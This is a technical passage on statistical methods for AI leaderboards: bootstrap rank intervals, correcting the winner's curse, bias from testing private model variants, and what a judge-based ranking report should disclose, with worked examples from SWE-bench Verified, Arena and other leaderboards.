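One can use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for each system's rank by resampling the items, ranking the systems again each time, and taking the middle 95% of its ranks. Reports on the international PISA tests of school pupils give ranges of ranks computed this way. When systems are nearly tied, though, these intervals can contain the true rank far less than 95% of the time.

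The bootstrap treats gaps that arose by chance as real. Suppose five systems are equally good, but one happens to score one standard error above its true value and the others score exactly theirs. On new sets of items, each of the others would beat the lucky system half the time, and its average place would be third. In the bootstrap, the lucky system starts one standard error ahead, so each of the others overtakes it in only 24% of resamples. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, calculate that its average place is 1.95 and that the variance of its place is 1.4 instead of 2. The bootstrap therefore ranks the system too high and makes its position look too stable.

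Adding more items doesn't solve this, because the lucky gap and the noise shrink at the same rate. The ordinary bootstrap still works for differences between scores, which change smoothly, but it fails for ranks because a tiny change in score can move a system several places.

The failure gets worse as more systems are tied. If 100 systems are equally good, every rank interval should include first place. But a system with an average score will hardly ever come first in a resample, so its bootstrap interval will exclude first place. Mogstad and colleagues prove that the bootstrap does not reliably reach its stated coverage with more than two systems, and that with ties its coverage approaches zero as the number of systems grows.

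Neuhof and Benjamini measured the effect in simulations with 10 or 30 systems.

| | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Holm's correction | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The target coverage was between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the setting. Holm's intervals met it but were wider than necessary. To count as correct in the simulations, an interval had to contain all the ranks that tied systems share, which is a demanding standard. Exact ties are unlikely between real systems, but near-ties cause similar problems.

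Hall and Miller recommend the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws resamples smaller than the original sample. With 300 items drawn from 1,000, the noise in each resample is 1.8 times as large as in the full sample, while the gaps that arose by chance in the original sample are no larger. Tied systems therefore swap places more often, as they should. But small resamples also blur real differences. In theory, the method works when each gap is either clearly larger than the noise in a resample or much smaller than the noise in the full sample. It can still fail for gaps in between.

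Hall and Miller give the example of 75 Australian schools ranked by the share of final exams in which students earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that averaged more than 14 places wide. Resamples of about a third of the exams made the intervals 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the places.

### Ranks on a new task

All the intervals so far concern a system's overall rank. Someone who wants to use a system for a new task may care more about how its rank varies between tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini propose a rank prediction interval for this purpose:

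1. Calculate Holm's rank interval for the system on each of N tasks.
2. Sort the best places from all the tasks and take the one in position (N + 1) × a/2, rounded down.
3. Sort the worst places and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up.

Here a is the chance of error allowed for differences between tasks. Suppose a system's rank intervals on seven tasks are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–7 and 6–8. With a = 0.5, the method takes the second-smallest best place and the sixth-smallest worst place, which gives an interval of 1 to 7.

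If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, the interval contains the system's true rank on it with a probability of at least 1 − a minus the error rate of the separate intervals. With a = 0.5 and 95% intervals, this minimum is only 45%. Neuhof and Benjamini used these settings for both of their real examples, so their results describe roughly the middle half of tasks. Actual coverage can be much higher, and was between 73% and 99% in simulations with a = 0.5 and no ties or correlations between systems.

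Adding tasks may not narrow a prediction interval, because the interval reflects how much the system's true rank varies between tasks as well as the uncertainty about its rank on each task. A wide interval can therefore have two causes. On a benchmark of 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini found that two methods for analysing tables had identical prediction intervals, although one had an uncertain rank on most datasets and the other had a precise rank on some and an uncertain rank on others.

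Average scores can also hide how much a ranking depends on the task. The same paper compared 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The models fell into several distinct groups on high-school macroeconomics, but their intervals overlapped almost completely on abstract algebra, so the results for that subject gave no basis for preferring any of them.

A judge-based leaderboard could treat coding, summarising and translation as separate tasks, provided that the categories do not share prompts. Prompts in the Arena dataset often belonged to several categories, so Neuhof and Benjamini did not calculate prediction intervals for it.

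### The winner's curse

The top-ranked system's score is also too high on average, because good luck helps a system reach first place. Economists call this the winner's curse. It happens even if every system's score is unbiased before the ranking.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true pass rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The higher-scoring model's score averaged 51.51%, but its true pass rate averaged 50.28%. The worse model scored higher 43% of the time.

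The same effect distorts scores further down the table. Among equally good systems, those near the top are usually overrated and those near the bottom underrated. To correct this, Xu and colleagues use the m-out-of-n bootstrap:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the benchmark's N, with replacement. They set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Keep all the systems' results on a task together.
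2. Rank the systems on these tasks.
3. For each place, subtract the score that the system in that place has on the full benchmark from its score in the resample.
4. Average this excess over 5,000 resamples and multiply it by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.
5. Subtract the result from the published score in that place.

In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, 173 entries, each a language model and the software that ran it, had tried to fix 500 software problems. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. The estimated excess in the score was 1.12 percentage points for first place and less for second. Because the leaders tied, each had the average of the two estimates, 0.90 points, subtracted from its score, which left 78.3%. After adjustment, the gap between the leaders and the third entry shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1.

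This correction is large compared with the usual gains on leaderboards. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence of that.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the systems on one half, and checked their scores on the other. The top-ranked system's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Using half of the tasks makes the bias about 1.4 times as large as on the full benchmark.

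In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the leader's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it only to 0.46. The typical error of the leader's score fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the average bias but does not measure how much luck affected a particular leader's score.

The method can also overcorrect. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the better one almost always won and the true bias was only 0.008 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points on average. Smaller resamples made this worse because they made a clear lead look uncertain. Xu and colleagues' proof that the correction works assumes groups of exactly equal systems with clear gaps between the groups, a pattern rarely found on real leaderboards.

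More tasks reduce the winner's curse, but slowly. For a leaderboard like SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that limiting the expected bias to 1 point takes about 630 tasks, and limiting it to half a point takes about 2,500.

### Rank probabilities and tiers

The same resamples show how often each system takes each place. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues report the middle 80% of each system's places, which ranged from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 1 to 7 for the third entry.

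These intervals describe where a system tends to rank on a new draw of tasks. They are not confidence intervals like those from Holm's method, because they don't guarantee 80% coverage of the true rank, either for one system or for all systems at once. Each resample has only 268 tasks, so its noise is 37% larger than the full benchmark's. The extra noise helps with near-ties but makes clear differences look less certain.

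To form tiers, the method goes down the leaderboard and adds each system to the current tier as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one place. The first system that would break this condition starts a new tier. In the four-system example, the rank intervals of A, B and C all contain places 1 to 3, so these systems form one tier and D forms another. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier contained 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 intervals included sixth place.

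All the systems in a tier must share a possible place. If each only had to overlap with its neighbour, a tier could stretch down the whole leaderboard and include systems that are far apart. But a boundary between tiers doesn't prove that the systems on either side differ. If the place shared by a tier is sixth, a system with an interval of 7 to 25 starts a new tier, even though the data hardly separate it from a system in the first tier with an interval of 5 to 21.

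The size of a tier also depends on the confidence level and the resampling method. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grew from 13 to 24 entries. Grouping problems by code repository when resampling reduced it to four, but that test had only 12 groups and used the noise level of the full benchmark. A leaderboard that publishes tiers therefore needs to publish both the confidence level and the resampling method.

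Xu and colleagues also applied their method to two benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the raw win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, without the usual correction for length. On WildBench, whose data are from 2024, GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 10 using a checklist, and the table gives this score as a percentage. The last row is an example with only 50 tasks, from a benchmark that has an answer key.

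| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

The two judge-based leaderboards, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, look much more decisive than SWE-bench Verified. They have more tasks, and on WildBench the adjustment is only 0.01 points on the original ten-point scale. The correction also passed the split-half test on both, reducing the average error for first place from 0.96 points to 0.11 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 0.14 to −0.03 on WildBench.

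But small tiers show only that the ranking is precise for this judge. Xu and colleagues used the stored answers and verdicts, and they note that the effect of rerunning the judge would need to be assessed separately. Resampling tasks also can't reveal a judge's preference that helps or hurts a system throughout the benchmark, so a different judge might produce an equally small top tier of different systems.

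### Choosing among private variants

Selection can also happen before a score reaches the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about two standard errors too high on average. With 3,500 votes per variant, that is about 12 Elo points, close to Messing's projection for human voting. If the variants differ in quality, only part of the winner's lead is luck.

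The correction for the winner's curse cannot remove this bias because it uses only the systems in the table. The 26 rejected variants are missing from it, and readers may not know they existed. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their method does not address.

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This stops a company from advertising the score of a version that nobody can use, but the company can still test many versions and release the one with the highest rating. That version's published score then includes the votes that made it look best.

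Votes cast after the release gradually dilute the bias. If a model has 3,500 votes from before its release and collects another 31,500 afterwards, the bias shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, from 12 points to roughly 1.

A judge-based benchmark with a fixed set of public prompts has no such stream of new data. A developer can privately run the judge on any number of variants, and the chosen variant keeps its lucky score as long as the prompts and the judge stay the same. Messing projects that the possible gain is also larger with a single judge than with human voting. The operator can remove the advantage by grading each released system on prompts that its developer has not used for selection.

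## Writing up a judge-based ranking

Suppose a company wants to rank three systems, A, B and C, that answer customers' questions. Each system answers the same 300 prompts once, and a main judge passes or fails every answer. The company then runs three checks. The main judge grades the answers to 60 randomly chosen prompts four more times, which makes five runs in all. A check judge from another developer grades all 900 answers once. People label A's and B's answers to 80 random prompts and C's answers to 40 of those prompts, for a total of 200 answers. C gets fewer labels because the main judge passed far fewer of its answers.

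### The finished table

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, main judge (95% interval) | 78% (73 to 82) | 73% (68 to 78) | 50% (44 to 56) |
| Rank interval | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Pass rate corrected with human labels (95% interval) | 73% (64 to 81) | 72% (64 to 79) | 48% (36 to 59) |
| Good answers the judge failed | 4 of 58 | 4 of 57 | 2 of 19 |
| Bad answers the judge passed | 8 of 22 | 5 of 23 | 3 of 21 |
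| Disagreement between two runs | 4.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Pass rate, check judge | 71% | 72% | 46% |

The rank intervals come from paired differences. A passed 40 prompts that B failed, and B passed 25 that A failed, so A leads by 5.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 10.2. That lead is 1.87 standard errors, below the 2.34 needed to separate two systems when the intervals cover all three comparisons at once. Both A and B are more than six standard errors ahead of C.

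The third row uses weighted prediction-powered inference. Among the labelled answers, the judge passed 62 of A's and people passed 58, while for B the judge passed 58 and people passed 57. The correction lowers A's estimate by about 5 points and B's by about 1, which reduces A's lead to about 1 point. The margin of error on that lead is roughly 11 points if the two estimates are independent, and probably somewhat less because they share prompts.

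The judge may be too generous to A, but there is not enough evidence in the labels to prove it. The judge passed 36% of A's bad answers (interval 20% to 57%) and 22% of B's (interval 10% to 42%). Adding prompts would not settle this. About 670 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point lead under the main judge, but that lead might still come from the judge passing more of A's bad answers.

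The table needs a note with the settings, for example:

> The main judge was [exact version], run on 2–6 November 2026 at temperature 0.3, grading one answer at a time. The check judge was [exact version], run on the same dates with the same prompt and temperature. The appendix contains the full prompt. Scores use the first run. Over five runs on 180 answers to 60 prompts, pairs of runs disagreed on 6.8% of verdicts on average (95% interval 4% to 10%, from resampling prompts). Score intervals account for the choice of prompts and the randomness in answers and verdicts, but not for the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt. Rank intervals hold for all three systems at once, under the main judge. All three systems passed 112 prompts, and all three failed another 30. Every verdict was readable.

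### What the company can claim

| Supported by the data | Claims too much |
|---|---|
| Both judges and the human labels put A and B clearly ahead of C on questions like these. The data do not show whether A or B is better. The main judge put A 5 points ahead (95% interval −0.2 to 10.2), but the check judge put B 1 point ahead. | A is the best system for customer service, with an accuracy of 78%. The judge is highly reliable, agreeing with itself 93% of the time, and a second judge confirmed the ranking. |

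The second version is easy to write by accident because both of its numbers are real. But 78% is the judge's pass rate for A's answers, and people would probably pass about 73% of them. The judge's 93% agreement with itself doesn't show that its verdicts are right. The check judge confirmed only that C is last.

### What to report, most important first

The judge's version comes first because every other figure describes that judge. The items that could change the systems' ranking come next, followed by those that help a reader interpret or repeat the measurements.

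| Item | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Judge version and dates | Whether old and new scores come from the same judge |
| 2. Error rates against human labels, for each system | Whether the judge is more generous to one system than to another |
| 3. Results under a second judge | Whether the order depends on the choice of judge |
| 4. What the interval includes | Whether it allows for new prompts, new answers or another judge, or only for a rerun |
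| 5. Resampling unit | Whether related items have made the interval too narrow |
| 6. Grading prompt | What the judge was looking for, and whether another team could repeat the grading |
| 7. Order of the answers, in pairwise judging | Whether a system gained from its position |
| 8. Number of runs | Whether a score rests on single verdicts or on averages |
| 9. Agreement between runs, with its interval | How many verdicts would change in a rerun, and how precisely the study measured this |
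| 10. Spread of the items | Whether a low reliability coefficient comes from an erratic judge or from similar answers |
| 11. Temperature and reasoning settings | Whether the repeat study used the same settings as the ranking |

Kargi and Salinas point out that a provider can withdraw a closed model or update it without notice, so a result may be impossible to check later if the report doesn't state which model version was used.

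The confidence level belongs with item 4. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, shows intervals of plus or minus one standard error on its main charts. Such an interval has about 68% coverage, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will see differences that the data don't support. Epoch AI also reports that other organisations often leave out the prompt and temperature, which makes it hard to tell why two published scores for the same model differ.

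The number of unreadable verdicts belongs with item 8. In Louis Zhu's test, for example, counting Claude Haiku 4.5's 30 unreadable outputs as errors lowers its accuracy on pass-or-fail decisions from 92.8% to 79.5%.

### Published recommendations and their cost

Four recent publications offer a procedure or checklist for this work, and they emphasise different things.

| Recommendation | What it asks for |
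|---|---|
| Minimum Viable Validation Protocol (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa or alpha beside raw agreement; both answer orders; at least three runs at temperature 0 without caching; two benchmarks of different kinds; a check for position bias whenever repeat agreement exceeds 0.95 |
| Four reporting lines (Zhu) | The number and spread of the answers beside any reliability coefficient; the same coefficient computed on correct labels; no comparison of the dependability index with accuracy; rates of wrong passes and wrong failures, overall and for each line of the checklist |
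| Reporting checklist (Zhu and Zhang) | 24 items on the judge's identity, pilot measurements, thresholds, definition of the measurement, logging and disclosure |
| Judge Reliability Harness (Dev and colleagues) | Automated tests with rewritten, reformatted, longer, shorter and duplicated answers |

Norman and colleagues require running the judge several times on identical prompts, while Zhu objects that these repeats measure only sampling noise and prefers to vary the wording of the instructions. Zhu is right if the claim is about how the judge would behave under other reasonable prompts. But a wording test still needs identical repeats as a baseline, run at the temperature used in the real evaluation rather than at 0 by default.

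A second disagreement is over the main figure for the judge's accuracy. Norman and colleagues would lead with kappa, whereas only the last of Zhu's four lines describes the judge directly. In the worked example, kappa against human labels is 0.60 for A and 0.72 for B. This suggests that the judge does worse on A, but the counts of wrong passes and wrong failures are needed to show whether its errors help or hurt A. Those counts can also show what to fix. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines could remove many of the errors.

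Norman and colleagues also set fixed thresholds, which Zhu and Zhang warn against. Under Zhu and Zhang's rule, a team measures the judge's noise in a pilot, then simulates the proposed threshold to check that a sound judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. The 0.10 limit on position bias in Norman and colleagues' protocol shows the need for this check, since a judge that reversed 19% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places would pass. Without ties, a judge's position bias can be at most half its order flip rate. Reporting the order flip rate itself would show how often the judge reversed its verdicts.

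Good evidence supports the advice to use two benchmarks. Ranked by kappa among 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Judging both benchmarks once in each order takes about 5,500 calls and no new labels. A good result on both still doesn't replace labels on the developer's own task, which may differ from either benchmark.

The harness, which Dev and colleagues built at the research institute RAND, is the easiest to try. It is open source, and eight tests on ten answers take 80 judge calls, plus the calls that create and check the altered answers. One test rewrites an answer so that it should receive the opposite verdict, which reveals judge errors without a labelling project. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, four judges on average gave the expected verdict on only half of these rewritten answers.

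Ten answers per test are enough to find an obvious fault but not to compare judges. A judge that gets 7 of 10 right has an accuracy interval from 40% to 89%. People also need to review the altered answers when they are complicated. On AgentHarm, which tests AI agents, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts that the tool had altered to break the rules.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. In their tests on student essays, the judges gave the expected score to between 35% and 52.5% of the essays after three kinds of layout change, compared with 60% after paraphrasing. But they gave the expected score to only 37.5% of unaltered duplicates, so the layout may have had little to do with the low percentages. Anyone who uses the harness should compare each test with the result for identical copies.

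### How far to pin down the judge

Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels of certainty about which model did the judging.

| Level | What the developer records | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model name | A claim about the service during the study |
| L1 | A version fixed by the provider | The same model weights, though the output may still vary |
| L2 | The developer's own copy of the weights, with the software, hardware type and deterministic settings | Much more repeatable output, after a test under realistic load |

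L1 is realistic for a small team and usually costs nothing extra. The team should also log the model name returned with each response, since a general name can start to point to a new version. Some services also return an identifier for the system behind the response, but it is a poor guide to stability. In one day of Zhu and Zhang's tests, OpenAI's service returned 19 different identifiers. Pairs of responses agreed 85% of the time when their identifiers matched and 88% when they differed.

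Of the 24 checklist items, eight need only automatic logging and nine need only writing. The other seven need a pilot, which Zhu and Zhang estimate at about 2% of the calls in their own study. That is still about 1,000 calls, equal to two-fifths of the judge calls in the worked example. A small team can use its 60-prompt repeat study as the pilot, and if it doesn't set pass-or-fail thresholds, it can skip the items about them.

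The worked example takes 2,520 judge calls: 900 to score the answers, 720 for the extra repeats and 900 for the check judge. At 2,000 input tokens per call, that is about 5 million tokens. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, so the input would cost about $1 to $25. Any reasoning the judge writes would add to that cost. If each human label takes five minutes, the 200 labels take about 17 hours.

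Labour is therefore the main expense, and skipping the repeats or the second judge saves very little. A team that cannot afford 200 labels should still label some answers from each of the top systems, since a judge's errors matter most where the ranking is close. For a ranking, it is rarely worthwhile for a team to run its own server to reach L2, because averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the effect of noise in single verdicts.

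### What leaderboards publish in late 2026

Current practice varies widely. The table lists items that three judge-based leaderboards publish.

| Leaderboard | Published items |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, benchmark of office tasks | Judge models and their reasoning settings; prompt for the pass-or-fail checks; how it assigns judges; number of attempts per task; changes to the rating method |
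| *MÖVE*, German public sector | Judge model, temperature and seed; 95% intervals and resampling method; size of the top tier; repeat runs; agreement among three judges; effect of rewording the systems' prompts |
| Arena-Hard, as Kargi and Salinas found it in May 2026 | Win rates with margins of error, under more than one judge |

Artificial Analysis describes its judges in unusual detail. Its panel for pairwise comparisons consists of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, both on high reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol on medium. Each pass-or-fail check always goes to the same judge, so no system can lose points there by being assigned a harsher judge. Pairwise comparisons lack this protection, although the company balances judge assignments across matches.

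The date matters for this leaderboard because the overall index uses the rating a model had when the company added it. Later comparisons don't update that rating in the index, so any luck in it remains. With version 1.1 of the office benchmark, the company also changed how it fits the ratings. The scores shifted but the order stayed largely the same, and a reader comparing scores across the two versions could mistake the effect of the new method for a change in the models.

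*MÖVE* reports the most about its own uncertainty. Its judge, GPT-4o Mini, gave the lowest score of three judges on 90% of the samples when rating whether answers stayed faithful to their sources. Krippendorff's alpha among the three judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, depending on the measure. Another judge might therefore have produced a different ranking, and the score intervals don't account for that possibility.

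*MÖVE* also shows how much a top tier depends on what the score is meant to represent. In question answering, 16 of the 39 models share the top tier when every dataset has equal weight. If larger datasets counted for more, the tier would shrink to four. The developers kept equal weights, despite the wider intervals, because their own datasets, which are closest to the work of German authorities, are small and would otherwise count for less.

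Any leaderboard could keep a dated change log with little effort. On October 12, 2026, Arena recorded that a language model had replaced a set of simple rules for deciding when an AI agent had made a mistake with a computer command. The old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Arena renamed the measure at the same time, from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability", which makes readers less likely to compare old and new scores by accident.
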